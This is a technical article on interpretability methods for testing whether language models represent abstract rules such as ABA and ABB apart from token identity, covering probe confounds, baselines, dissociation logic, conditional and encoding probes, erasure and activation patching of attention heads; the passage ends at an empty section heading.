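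In a typical rule experiment, both vocabularies use the same template, with the same separators and the same number of examples. If the template differs between rules, that difference will remain when the words change, as with the pattern lengths in Zhang and colleagues' CKA test. A researcher could hold out the template as well as the vocabulary, for instance by training on items with commas and testing on items with line breaks. Success would rule out cues tied to a particular layout, but a cue such as length could still remain.

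### What the input gives away by itself

A researcher can measure how well an input-only baseline does instead of trying to list every cue. The baseline has no access to the model and predicts the same label as the probe using only the text or a reduced version of it.

An informal experiment from 2026 used such a baseline to test whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, keeps track of a changing state. The model read about 4,000 simulated sessions on a login page. Three failed logins locked the account, and logging out reset the count. A session could be in one of six states, including "logged in", "two failures" and "locked", but the transcript never named the state. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the state 88.6% of the time, while always choosing the most common state would have scored 20%. However, a classifier that used only the transcript scored 76.9%, so the text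 alone could account for most of the probe's accuracy.

The more revealing comparison used only the points where the order of events mattered. A login followed by a logout leaves a different state from a logout followed by a login, although the events are the same. If b is the collection of events without their order, the best that any order-blind method can do is to choose the most common state for each collection:

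ceiling = Σ_b max_y p(b, y)

At these points, a method that only counted events could score at most 60.4%. The probe scored 80.8%, so the activations contained information about the order of events. This ceiling is a better comparison than any particular baseline because it applies to every method that ignores order, including untried ones. A classifier trained on word counts reached only 53%.

The probe beat the ceiling but still couldn't decode the whole state. Where order mattered, it distinguished "two failures" from "locked" with only 50.8% accuracy, which is about chance. Across all the sessions, it correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time immediately after a failed login, but only 10% of the time after five to eight uneventful turns, when it usually predicted "locked". The experimenters concluded that the model becomes more certain of the lock as time passes.

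The probe may have learned to detect how many uneventful turns follow a failed login, a simpler cue that could produce the same pattern. A lock lasts for the rest of the session, whereas the "two failures" state ends at the next login attempt, so a long run of uneventful turns is evidence of a lock. Matching the two states on the number of these turns would test this.

### An order-blind cue in the six-rule experiment

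The same reasoning shows that Zhang and colleagues' six rules create a cue that their paper does not discuss. In a complete example of AABA, ABAA or ABBB, one word occurs three times, while in AABB, ABAB and ABBA each word occurs twice. Someone who received an item's words in random order could therefore narrow the six rules to three by checking whether any word occurs three times. If the examples in an item share no words, the best accuracy achievable without word order is 33.3%, twice the score from guessing.

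An ordinary word-count classifier would miss this cue, which is the number of times a word repeats. That number stays the same when the vocabulary changes, but the classifier learns a separate weight for each word, and none of those weights apply to a new vocabulary. It would therefore score at chance and give false reassurance that the cue is absent.

The cue becomes more serious in combination with the item's last three words, which already narrow the rules down to two. One rule in each remaining pair uses a word three times and the other doesn't:

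| Pattern of the last three words | A word occurs three times | Each word occurs twice |
|---|---|---|
| AAB | AABA | AABB |
| ABA | ABAA | ABAB |
| ABB | ABBB | ABBA |

A probe could therefore score 100% by combining the pattern of the last three words with a count of repetitions in the complete examples, without any information about word order in those examples. Accuracy above 50% still shows that the activations contain information about the examples, but that information could be only how often their words repeat.

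A researcher could remove both cues by stopping each item after the second complete example and using only AABB, ABAB and ABBA. The counts are then identical and no example is unfinished. The three rules differ only in where the repetitions fall, so a probe can't tell them apart without information about order.

### Untrained models as a baseline

Some cues involve word order but are available to a probe even if the model has not been trained. A researcher can check for these by running the probe on a model with the same architecture and random weights. Such a model combines words and positions in arbitrary ways, and these combinations may be enough for the probe to succeed.

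He and colleagues compared their probes with this baseline and with probes trained on the words in the prompt or on random numbers. For subject number, as in "The keys to the cabinet", the word and random-number probes stayed near chance in Pythia-6.9B, while their own probe was nearly perfect by step 512 of training, so they could reasonably conclude that the model had learned something.

The result was different for a task about who receives an object. One prompt mentions Lisa and Jane, says that Jane waited, and ends with "Lisa gave the ring to". The probe had to predict whether the recipient was the first or second name. It scored 92.8% on the untrained model, so He and colleagues write that learning can't fully explain the probe's early success. If a rule study reports 90% transfer without testing an untrained model, an untrained model could score just as high.

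### Role, current token or correct answer

A confusing cue is hardest to notice when it is part of the task. At the end of an unfinished pattern, a probe may detect which word fills a role, which word the model has just read, or which word comes next. In the experiment described earlier, Li and Webb trained probes on one rule and tested them on the other to separate roles from answers, but this design appears to leave roles confounded with the current token.

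Each item ended with an unfinished example, called the query. The query always used the same two tokens, here called "hat" and "bee", and only their order varied. At each layer, the probe predicted whether "hat" was the correct answer. Li and Webb used 400 items per rule and averaged the results for the two directions of transfer, ABA to ABB and ABB to ABA.

They scored the same predictions in two ways. The role score counts a prediction as right if it follows the role that the probe learned to detect, and the answer score counts it as right if it identifies the correct answer. The answer changes role between the two rules, so every prediction that is right by one score is wrong by the other:

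| Layer | Role score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7 to 11 | 0% | 100% |

Li and Webb interpret the results from layers 0 to 4 as evidence that early layers represent role identity abstractly. Their description of the task suggests a simpler explanation, which they do not discuss. The query always presents role A first and role B second, so there are only four possible cases:

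| Rule | Query | Last token | Token in role A | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | hat bee | bee | hat | hat |
| ABA | bee hat | hat | bee | bee |
| ABB | hat bee | bee | hat | bee |
| ABB | bee hat | hat | bee | hat |

Whenever the last token is "bee", "hat" fills role A, and whenever it is "hat", "bee" does. A probe that reads only the last token would therefore get a role score of 100% and an answer score of 0%, as in layers 0 to 4. The residual stream at that position starts with the last token's embedding, so the probe should get these scores before the model has compared any tokens. Li and Webb report that, in their plots, states in the early layers clustered by token identity regardless of the rule, which fits this explanation.

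The results from layers 7 to 11 are more robust. The last token points to opposite answers under the two rules, so a probe that read only that token would get an answer score of zero. Those layers must therefore combine the query with the rule.

Even so, a role score of zero in the late layers doesn't mean that they have lost the role or the token. As a simplification, suppose that the state contains two signals in perpendicular directions u and v, each of length 1:

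h = a·s·u + b·t·v

Here s is +1 if the last token is "bee" and −1 if it is "hat", while t is +1 if the answer is "hat" and −1 if it is "bee". The positive numbers a and b are the strengths of the signals. In ABA items s and t are always equal, so the training data can't tell the probe which one to use. A regularised linear probe uses both in proportion to their strength, in the direction a·u + b·v. In ABB items t = −s, and the score is

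a²s + b²t = (a² − b²)s

The probe follows the last token on every item if a is larger than b, and the answer on every item if b is larger. The role score can therefore drop from 100% to 0% when the answer signal becomes larger than the token signal, even though both are present at every layer. Noise would produce intermediate scores where the two signals are nearly equal, as in layers 5 and 6.

Training the probe on both rules together would show whether the late layers still carry the token or role. Across the combined data, the answer doesn't predict which token fills role A, so the probe can't use the answer as a substitute. A test of the early layers needs to keep the last token fixed. With the queries "hat jar" and "bee jar", a probe that reads only "jar" can't tell which token fills role A. To succeed, the probe would need information that attention has brought from the previous position.

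That would still not quite establish a representation of role. Role A always comes first in the query, so a probe could be reading "the token before this one". Role varies independently of position only in the complete example, whose third token fills role A under ABA and role B under ABB. In the matched contexts described earlier, which follow different rules but share a third token, Li and Webb found three early attention heads that responded to the difference in role. The outputs of these heads were similar for examples of the same rule, even when their tokens differed. This is much better evidence of an abstract code than the decoder's perfect score in layers 0 to 4.

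## What a gap between the two probes can and cannot show

Suppose a researcher has balanced the words, removed the cues that imitate a rule and given both probes enough training data. The experiment then gives two scores at each layer, the rule probe's cross-vocabulary transfer and the token-identity probe's accuracy. Each score can be well above chance or close to it, so there are four possible outcomes:

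| Rule transfer | Token identity | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The vocabularies share a code for the rule, and the words are still readable | Whether the model uses the rule |
| High | Low | The vocabularies share a code for the rule | Whether the words are gone or only hard for this probe to read |
| Low | High | The words are readable | Whether the model encodes the rule differently for different words |
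| Low | Low | Very little | Whether the layer, the position, the probe or the amount of data is to blame |

High transfer is equally good evidence for an abstract rule whether token accuracy is high or low, because token accuracy only shows how well a probe can also decode token identity at that layer.

When the rule probe transfers poorly to new words and token accuracy is high, the rule probe's accuracy on familiar words helps to explain the poor transfer. If the activations encode only the words, and the words are balanced across the rules, a linear rule probe will perform at chance even on the vocabulary it was trained on. If the probe does well on that vocabulary but fails on new words, the activations encode the rule in a form tied to particular words.

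### Three codes with six rules and 20 words

A worked example shows how little the token score reveals about abstraction. Take six rules and a vocabulary V₁ of 20 words, and let every word come last equally often under every rule. V₂ has 20 different words. Ignore noise, and let h be the activation for rule i and last word t. In each code below, all the vectors r, e and u have length 1 and are at right angles to each other:

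- Invariant code: h = rᵢ
- Factorised code: h = rᵢ + eₜ
- Pair code, with a separate direction for every rule–word pair: h = uᵢₜ

For the invariant code, a linear rule probe can use the direction wᵢ = rᵢ for each rule, which scores 1 for the correct rule and 0 for the others in both vocabularies. The token-identity probe performs at chance, because all 20 words produce the same activation.

The same rule directions work for the factorised code, because the word makes no difference to the score:

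rᵢ · (rⱼ + eₜ) = rᵢ · rⱼ

The rule probe therefore transfers perfectly. The token-identity probe can use the directions eₜ and is also always right.

With the pair code, the rule probe has to add up the 20 directions that belong to each rule:

wᵢ = Σₜ uᵢₜ

This again scores 1 for the correct rule and 0 for the others, so the probe makes no mistakes on V₁. But the activations for V₂ are at right angles to everything it learned. Every rule scores 0, and the probe guesses. The token-identity probe succeeds by adding up the six directions that belong to each word. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

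| Code | Rule, familiar words | Rule, new vocabulary | Token identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Factorised | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pair | 100 | 16.7 | 100 |

The factorised code and the pair code have the same token accuracy and the same rule accuracy on familiar words, so only transfer distinguishes them. A high token score is therefore compatible with abstraction. Token accuracy also dips in the middle layers on ordinary text, so a low score doesn't establish abstraction.

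A model that follows rules should also contain token information, because it needs the words to complete a pattern. After "hat bee bee", the rule ABBA determines that the next word fills role A, but a code for ABBA doesn't contain "hat", the word the model has to output. The model must either keep "hat" at the last position or fetch it from an earlier one with attention. A single layer could still have an invariant code, but the model as a whole can't discard the words.

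Real activations may mix all three codes. Suppose that h = a·rᵢ + b·eₜ + c·uᵢₜ, and that the probe uses the average activation for each rule as that rule's direction. The correct rule then beats the others by

a² + c²/20 on familiar words

a² on new words

Without noise, any positive a gives perfect transfer, however large c is. Perfect transfer therefore shows that the two vocabularies share rule directions, but not that the code has no word-specific parts. With noise, a smaller lead means more errors, so a large c produces a gap between familiar and new words.

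### Cross-condition generalisation in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode variables from recorded neurons. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) trained monkeys to respond to four images by releasing a button or continuing to hold it. For two of the images, a correct response earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and rewards switched to a second scheme without warning. Nothing on the screen indicated which scheme, or context, was in force. After a switch, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new scheme, so they seem to have inferred the context.

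Four images in two contexts make eight conditions. An ordinary decoder is trained on some trials from all eight and tested on the other trials. Bernardi and colleagues measured cross-condition generalisation by training a linear decoder on some conditions and testing it on the rest. For example, it might learn to tell the contexts apart on rewarded images and then be tested on unrewarded ones. They call a variable abstract if the decoder generalises better than it would if the conditions were at random positions in activation space. Randomly positioned conditions behave like the pair code. The paper also describes a clustered arrangement, which corresponds to the invariant code, and a factorised one.

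An ordinary decoder could read the context with about 90% accuracy both from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex just after an image appeared and from the anterior cingulate cortex in a period that ended just after the image appeared. Cross-condition generalisation was at chance in the prefrontal cortex but about 80% in the cingulate cortex, a difference that ordinary decoding alone would not have shown.

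A linear decoder can easily read variables that a system has no reason to represent. Bernardi and colleagues trained a simulated network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. A linear decoder could read all 35 groupings from the last hidden layer almost perfectly, but it generalised significantly to new digits only for the two groupings the network had learned to report.

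The monkeys' mistakes don't establish that generalisation is more closely related to behaviour than decoding is. Cross-condition generalisation for context was significantly lower on error trials in all three brain areas, while ordinary decoding accuracy was not. But in the two prefrontal areas the drops were of similar size, at 0.069 and 0.065 for generalisation and 0.063 and 0.053 for ordinary accuracy. The estimates for ordinary accuracy were also much noisier.

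Cross-vocabulary transfer is a form of cross-condition generalisation in which the conditions are sets of words. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes an even closer parallel, in which a decoder was trained to distinguish two contexts using one pair of colours and tested on another pair. Early in learning, neurons that distinguished the contexts for one pair tended not to distinguish them for the other. By the end of learning, the decoder generalised between the pairs.

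Bernardi and colleagues averaged over all the ways of choosing training and test conditions, whereas Zhang and colleagues used one pair of vocabularies. With 40 words, a researcher studying rules could draw many different pairs and report how much transfer varies among them.

Researchers could also test whether a probe can tell groups of rules apart. Six rules can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and one of these separates the rules that use a word three times from those that use each word twice. A probe that could read only this count would score 100% on that grouping and 67% on each of the other nine, while a probe that could read the full rule would score 100% on all ten.

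### Single and double dissociations

Zhang and colleagues call high rule transfer with low token accuracy a "double dissociation", a term from neuropsychology. In a single dissociation, damage to one part of the brain impairs one ability and spares another. For example, a patient might struggle to produce speech but still understand it. This could mean only that producing speech is harder, so any damage affects it first. A double dissociation adds a patient with the reverse pattern. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example, in which lesions in Broca's area impair speech production and lesions in Wernicke's area impair comprehension. Neuropsychologists take this as evidence that the two areas function relatively independently.

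A high rule score and a low token score at one layer are not a double dissociation in this sense, because a single layer is only one condition. The equivalent would compare two layers, with the rule easier to read at layer 15 than at layer 5 and the token harder to read. Zhang and colleagues come closer to this with their curves for Qwen3-8B-Base, writing that token identity became less recoverable over the depths where rule accuracy rose. In their appendix, though, they apply the term "double dissociation" to the two scores at a single layer.

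Even a true double dissociation may not show that two processes are involved. In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argued that a single process can produce both kinds of dissociation. They also objected that the usual inference assumes each manipulation affects only one process (selective influence), and wrote that most psychologists would reject this assumption.

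The first objection applies directly to probes. Suppose that layers differ in only one respect, how much they mix information from different positions. More mixing makes the rule easier to read and the last word harder to read. These made-up accuracies for layers 5 and 15 would then form a double dissociation, although only one thing has changed:

| Layer | Rule transfer | Token identity |
|---|---|---|
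| 5 | 30% | 90% |
| 15 | 70% | 50% |
| 25 | 50% | 40% |

Layer 25 is what rules out this explanation. Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a reversed association, in which two scores move in opposite directions between some conditions and in the same direction between others. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, set out why this works. Let both scores depend on a single process p:

R = f(p), T = g(p)

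If f and g are each always increasing or always decreasing, then R and T must always move together or always move in opposite directions. In the table, they move in opposite directions from layer 5 to layer 15 but both fall from layer 15 to layer 25, so no single process of this kind can explain all three layers. A researcher can check for a reversed association by plotting one probe's accuracy against the other's, with one point per layer.

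A reversed association still doesn't show that rule and token information vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counter-example in which one process completely determines the other. If p₂ = −p₁² and a score is p₁ + p₂, the score rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls, which is enough to produce a reversed association.

An ordinary double dissociation is enough to rule out a single process if that process could only affect both scores in the same direction. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves this by contradiction. If only one process were at work, the rising score would mean that it had increased, and the falling score that it had decreased. Noise is one such process, because cleaner activations should help both probes. If rule accuracy rises while token accuracy falls, a change in noise alone can't be responsible, but mixing can, because it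 helps one probe and hurts the other.

A dissociation between the probes is also weak evidence that a model has separate components for rules and words. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a case study that systematically damaged a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations typically don't reveal a system's modules.

Different claims about the two curves also need different assumptions. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, set these out for studies that compare people's awareness of a stimulus with its effect on their behaviour. Their categories carry over to probes:

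| Claim | Type of dissociation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accuracy changes while token accuracy stays at chance | Simple | The token-identity probe detects any change in token information |
| Rule accuracy is higher than token accuracy | Sensitivity | The two scores are on the same scale |
| Rule accuracy rises while token accuracy falls | Double | More information never systematically lowers a score |

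A simple dissociation assumes that the token probe registers every change in token information, which Schmidt and colleagues compare to having a barometer that never sticks. No real probe is that sensitive, so a flat token curve is poor evidence that token information is constant, let alone absent. A double dissociation needs the weakest assumption of the three kinds of dissociation, but a claim that a layer carries "more rule than token information" requires measuring both on a common scale.

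### Putting six-way and 20-way accuracy on one scale

The accuracies of the two probes aren't directly comparable, because a rule probe that chooses among six labels has less uncertainty to remove than a token-identity probe that chooses among 20. If K labels are equally common, this uncertainty (the entropy) is log₂K bits, or 2.58 bits for six rules and 4.32 bits for 20 words.

Suppose a probe is right with probability a and spreads its errors evenly over the other labels. The entropy that remains once we know its answer is

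H_rem = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(K − 1)]

and the share of entropy removed is

share = 1 − H_rem / log₂K

The same accuracy then corresponds to different amounts of information:

| Accuracy | Six rules: bits removed (share) | 20 words: bits removed (share) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.22 (9%) | 0.80 (19%) |
| 50% | 0.42 (16%) | 1.20 (28%) |
| 60% | 0.69 (27%) | 1.65 (38%) |
| 80% | 1.40 (54%) | 2.75 (64%) |

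A token-identity probe with 40% accuracy has removed 19% of its label entropy, while a rule probe with 50% accuracy has removed 16% of its own. The token-identity probe has also removed almost twice as many bits, despite its lower accuracy.

These figures are minimums, because errors that follow a pattern leave less uncertainty than random ones. For example, a probe that reads only the last three words of Zhang and colleagues' items is right half the time. By the formula, it removes at least 16% of the entropy, but it actually removes 61%, because those words rule out four of the six rules.

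It is better to use the probabilities that the probe assigns. If H_q is its average error in bits on held-out data, the share is

share = 1 − H_q / log₂K

The probe that receives only the last three words assigns a probability of one half to each of the two remaining rules. Its average error is 1 bit, and the formula correctly gives a share of 61%. The share can be negative if a probe assigns high probability to wrong rules. The researcher should then recalibrate that probe's probabilities on separate data before comparing it with another probe.

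Putting the two probes' scores on a common scale doesn't correct for unfair differences between the probes, such as the unequal training data in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. It also doesn't show how much of the rule information goes beyond the identity of the words.

### Conditional probing

Pimentel and colleagues measured what activations add to the words by probing both the activations and the word embeddings, then subtracting the embeddings' score from the activations' score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out a flaw in this method in *Conditional probing*. If activations encoded a word's part of speech only when the word itself left it ambiguous, they would score worse than the embeddings, because ambiguous words are fairly rare. The difference would be negative even though the activations contained information that the embeddings lacked.

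Their solution is to give both probes the baseline B, such as the word's embedding. If φ(X) is the activation for input X and Perf is a probe's performance, they calculate

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets mean that one vector is placed after the other, and 0 is a vector of zeros that fills the space where the activation would be. The activations now only have to supply what is missing from B. If performance is measured by the average error in bits, the result estimates

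I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

Here Y is the label, V is the chosen family of probes (such as all linear probes), and H_V is the lowest average error any probe in V can reach.

Conditional probing changed what the researchers concluded about depth. With plain subtraction, part-of-speech information in ELMo appeared to fall from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. With conditional probing, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, the part-of-speech information that was absent from the embeddings lasted into deeper layers, and only the information already in the embeddings decayed. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the embeddings did not change the trend.

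In a rule experiment, B can't be the full ordered sequence of words. That sequence determines the rule completely, so a sufficiently powerful probe would make no errors with B alone, and adding the activations couldn't improve its accuracy. Adding them could improve a linear probe, which can't compare the words, but the gain would measure how much of the comparison the model had already computed, not information beyond the words.

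The baseline should instead contain the cue that the researcher wants to exclude, such as a single word or an unordered set of words. For Zhang and colleagues' six rules, assuming that the examples in an item share no words, these baselines leave different amounts of rule information to find:

| Baseline | Rule information left to find |
|---|---|
| Last word | 2.58 bits |
| All the words, without their order | 1.58 bits |
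| Pattern of the last three words | 1 bit |
| Pattern of the last three words and the unordered words | 0 bits |

The researcher has to supply each cue in a form that the probe can use. For the unordered words, this could be a feature that equals 1 if any word occurs three times and 0 otherwise.

Conditional probing within one vocabulary doesn't distinguish a factorised code from a pair code. In the example with 20 words, both codes provide all 2.58 bits beyond the last word. To tell them apart, the researcher has to train both probes on one vocabulary and compare their errors on the other.

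### Erasing token directions and probing again

Another approach is to remove the words from the activations and see whether the rule is still readable. Let μₜ be the average activation for items that end in word t, and let μ be the average over all items. With 20 words, the differences μₜ − μ span at most 19 directions. If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space, the erased activation is

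h′ = h − QQᵀh

Every word now has the same average activation, so a linear softmax probe that minimises cross-entropy can do no better than guess the word. The researcher trains a new rule probe on h′. If the new probe fails where the original succeeded, the original depended on the directions that distinguish the words.

Erasing 19 of 4,096 directions should do little damage by chance, but the words must be balanced across the rules. If "bee" came last only under ABBA, its average activation would include the ABBA vector, and erasing the word would also erase part of the rule.

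The three codes show the limits of this method. The invariant code has no token directions to erase. For the other two, these are the accuracies after erasing each vocabulary's token directions separately, in per cent:

| Code | Rule, familiar words | Rule, new vocabulary | Token, linear probe | Token, MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Pair | 100 | 16.7 | 5 | 100 |

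After erasure, a linear probe on the pair code can no longer identify the words but can still identify the rule on familiar vocabulary. This result is not enough to show an abstract rule, because the pair code has no rule direction that works for new words. The erased activations still differ for every rule–word pair, so an MLP can recover every word. Researchers who use erasure therefore need to test transfer afterwards and look for the words with a non-linear probe. Running the rest of the model on the edited activations can also help test whether the model uses the rule.

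### Encoding probes

All the probes so far predict a label from the activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction and predict the activations from the labels. Their encoding probe is a ridge regression that takes several sets of features at once and reconstructs the activation vector. They score it by the share of the variance in held-out activations that it fails to explain:

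UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors, and SS_tot is the sum of squared differences between the activations and their average. The contribution of one set of features is measured by how much the unexplained variance rises when that set is removed and the regression is refit. If another set already carries the same information, the rise is small.

An encoding probe, which reconstructs a model's representations from a set of features, can reverse the impression that ordinary probes give of which features matter more. In wav2vec2, a speech model, linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But removing phonetic features from the encoding probe worsened its reconstruction more than removing the speaker's identity did. In a version of the model fine-tuned to identify speakers,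 phonetic features contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction of the top layers, although an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds there.

Shen and colleagues also tested BERT with lexical features, taken from fixed word vectors, and syntactic features such as part of speech and position in the sentence. Removing either set raised the unexplained variance, though removing the lexical features raised it more. The syntactic features therefore explained something that the lexical features did not.

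A rule experiment could use three sets of features: the rule, the last word, and the combination of the two. If every rule occurs equally often with every word, the variance divides exactly among them. For the three codes in the example, the shares are:

| Code | Rule | Word | Rule–word combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Factorised | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| Pair | 4% | 16% | 80% |

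This separates the factorised code from the pair code within a single vocabulary, which the two probes' accuracies could not do. It doesn't replace the transfer test, because a model could have a factorised code in each vocabulary but use different rule vectors in each.

The variance shares need careful reading because even the pair code, which has no general rule vector, shows 4% rule variance. This happens because the average over 20 words still differs slightly from rule to rule. Larger feature sets also tend to explain more variance. When Shen and colleagues compressed their lexical features in wav2vec2 from 100 dimensions to 25, the same number as their acoustic features, the lexical contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. They therefore advise caution in ranking different feature sets and consider comparisons of the same set across models more reliable.

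Variance also doesn't measure how much the model uses a direction. A rule direction could account for 2% of the variance and still be the only part of the activation that later layers use to predict the next word. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational, so it can't show what role a feature plays in the model's computation.

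## Testing whether the model uses the rule

A rule can be decodable from a model's activations and still have no effect on the output. Suppose that a model scores each possible next word v by uᵥ · h, where h is the final state, and that a rule probe reads ABBA along the direction r. Moving the state a distance c along r changes the score to

uᵥ · (h + c·r) = uᵥ · h + c(uᵥ · r)

If r is at right angles to every uᵥ, the last term is always zero. The probe could then be right every time even though removing the rule or replacing it with another would not change the words the model outputs. The same is true in earlier layers if no later layer responds to r.

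### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses the properties that a probe can read from its states in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as part of speech, from the states. They then projected the states to remove the directions the classifier used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until no linear classifier could recover the property. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited states. If the predictions got much worse, BERT had presumably been using something they had removed.

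Removing many directions can do damage whatever those directions encode, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

Across the properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property affected BERT's predictions. Probe accuracy therefore gave little information about which properties BERT used to make its predictions.

The method has the same weaknesses as erasing token directions. It removes only what a linear classifier can find, and it also removes anything else that shares the removed directions.

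### Patching with the last word held constant

Activation patching can test a more specific prediction than "the output will get worse". Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy some activations from the second run into the first, and check whether the first run's output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

Yang and colleagues designed pairs of prompts in which the copied activations come from the same token but a different rule. With the words used earlier, a pair might be:

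> ABA: cat dog cat, sun cup sun, hat bee
>
> ABB: dog cat cat, cup sun sun, bee hat

In both prompts, the two complete examples end in "cat" and "sun", and the correct next word is "hat". We then copy the activations at "cat" and "sun" from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the activations encode only those two words, the output shouldn't change, because the ABA prompt already had the same words there. If they encode the role that each word fills, the model should treat the prompt as ABB and output "bee". Copying the answer can't produce this result, because "bee" isn't the correct answer to either prompt.

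They measured the effect with a score based on logits, the numbers that a model assigns to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If f(c) gives the logits for the original prompt c, f(c\*) those for the patched prompt, y the original answer and y\* the answer expected after patching, the score is

s = (f(c\*)[y\*] − f(c\*)[y]) − (f(c)[y\*] − f(c)[y])

A positive score means patching moved the model towards the expected answer, but the output may stay the same. If "hat" leads "bee" by 6 logits before patching and by 4.5 afterwards, the score is 1.5 and the model still outputs "hat".

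Prompts matched on their last word can still differ in the word before it. In the example above, "cat" follows "dog" in one prompt and another "cat" in the other. The copied activation might contain the identities of both words, and a later layer might compare them. The change in output would then still show that the model uses the relation between the words, but it wouldn't show that the model had already worked out the relation at the patched position, or in a form that works for other words.

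The result is harder to interpret when the last word is not matched. Li and Webb used a similar pair of prompts and also found an effect at the last position of the unfinished example. They did not count it as clear evidence about the rule, because the token at that position also differed between the prompts.

### Three types of attention head

Each attention layer contains several heads, which separately move information between positions. Yang and colleagues patched individual heads in Llama-3.1 70B and found three groups that seem to complete the pattern in stages.

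Symbol abstraction heads in early layers compute the role of the last word in each complete example. Symbolic induction heads in intermediate layers use those roles to predict the role of the missing word. Retrieval heads in later layers then find the word that fills this role in the unfinished example.

The researchers used the pair of prompts above to find the first two groups. For symbol abstraction heads, they patched the last word of each complete example, and for symbolic induction heads, they patched the end of the whole prompt, which is also identical in both prompts because it is a separator. To find retrieval heads, they used two prompts with the same rule and swapped the two words of the unfinished example, for instance "hat bee" and "bee hat", which changes the answer.

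The model has 5,120 attention heads, so testing each one at the usual 5% level would produce about 256 false positives if none had any effect. The test therefore uses a stricter threshold, which keeps the chance of even one false positive across the whole model below 5%.

They also examined where the heads attend and what their outputs have in common. For the outputs, they took 40 sets of tokens and arranged each into four prompts that varied role and token separately. They then measured how similar a head's outputs were for every pair of prompts, and correlated these similarities with the pattern expected if only roles mattered and the pattern expected if only tokens mattered:

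| Head type | Where it attends | Correlation with role pattern | Correlation with token pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | From the last word of an example to the earlier word that matches it | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | From the end of the prompt to the last word of each complete example | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | From the end of the prompt to the word that should come next | 0.11 | 0.35 |

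The attention patterns fit the proposed roles well, but the outputs are less clear-cut. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the first two groups of heads preserve some information about the tokens. They trained a decoder to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of these heads, and it was more than 98% accurate on entirely different tokens. So heads that affect the model's output as a rule should can carry both an abstract code and token information. A study that accepted a rule only if token identity could be decoded no better than near chance would risk rejecting these heads.

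Yang and colleagues ablated (removed) heads on prompts that they had not used to select the heads. When they removed heads in order of patching score, starting with the highest, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero for all three types. They had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get a comparable effect when they chose heads at random or took the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers.

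Together, the patching and ablations are good evidence that the model needs these heads for the task, but not that it uses them only for abstract rules. Scores for symbolic induction heads were barely correlated with a standard measure of ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it (r = 0.11). But they were strongly correlated with scores for function vectors, which are summaries of whatever task a prompt's examples demonstrate (r = 0.86). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same.

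It is also unclear whether the symbolic induction heads predict a role or a position. As in Li and Webb's decoder experiment, the two coincide in the unfinished example, so "output the word in role B" and "output the second word" select the same word. Either instruction would change the answer from "hat" to "bee", and either would apply to any vocabulary, but a pointer to a position is simpler than a variable.

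### The GPT-2 exception

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching in 12 more models, for a total of 13 from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. With ten complete examples in the prompt, every model outside the GPT-2 family was nearly perfect at the task and had significant heads of all three types, in the expected order of depth.

The four GPT-2 models did poorly at the task. They had very few significant symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB, but the plots show significant heads of the other two types.

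This result weakly supports the proposed circuit. The models that struggled were the ones without clear symbol abstraction heads, but all four belong to one old family, GPT-2, and differ from the others in many ways. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 has about 2 billion, yet Gemma had all three types of head. Yang and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data may also matter.

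The GPT-2 result also shows that a significant score at the end of the prompt doesn't establish the whole circuit. Something at that position moves GPT-2 towards the other rule's answer, even though the heads that should supply the roles are mostly missing.

Patching revealed the same three stages on two harder tasks, letter-string analogies and verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. But head scores for the verbal analogies correlated weakly or even negatively with those for other tasks and relations. Yang and colleagues write in their conference slides that different tasks may involve different heads. A causal result for ABA and ABB therefore doesn't establish how models do abstract reasoning in general.

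### Swapping the role vector

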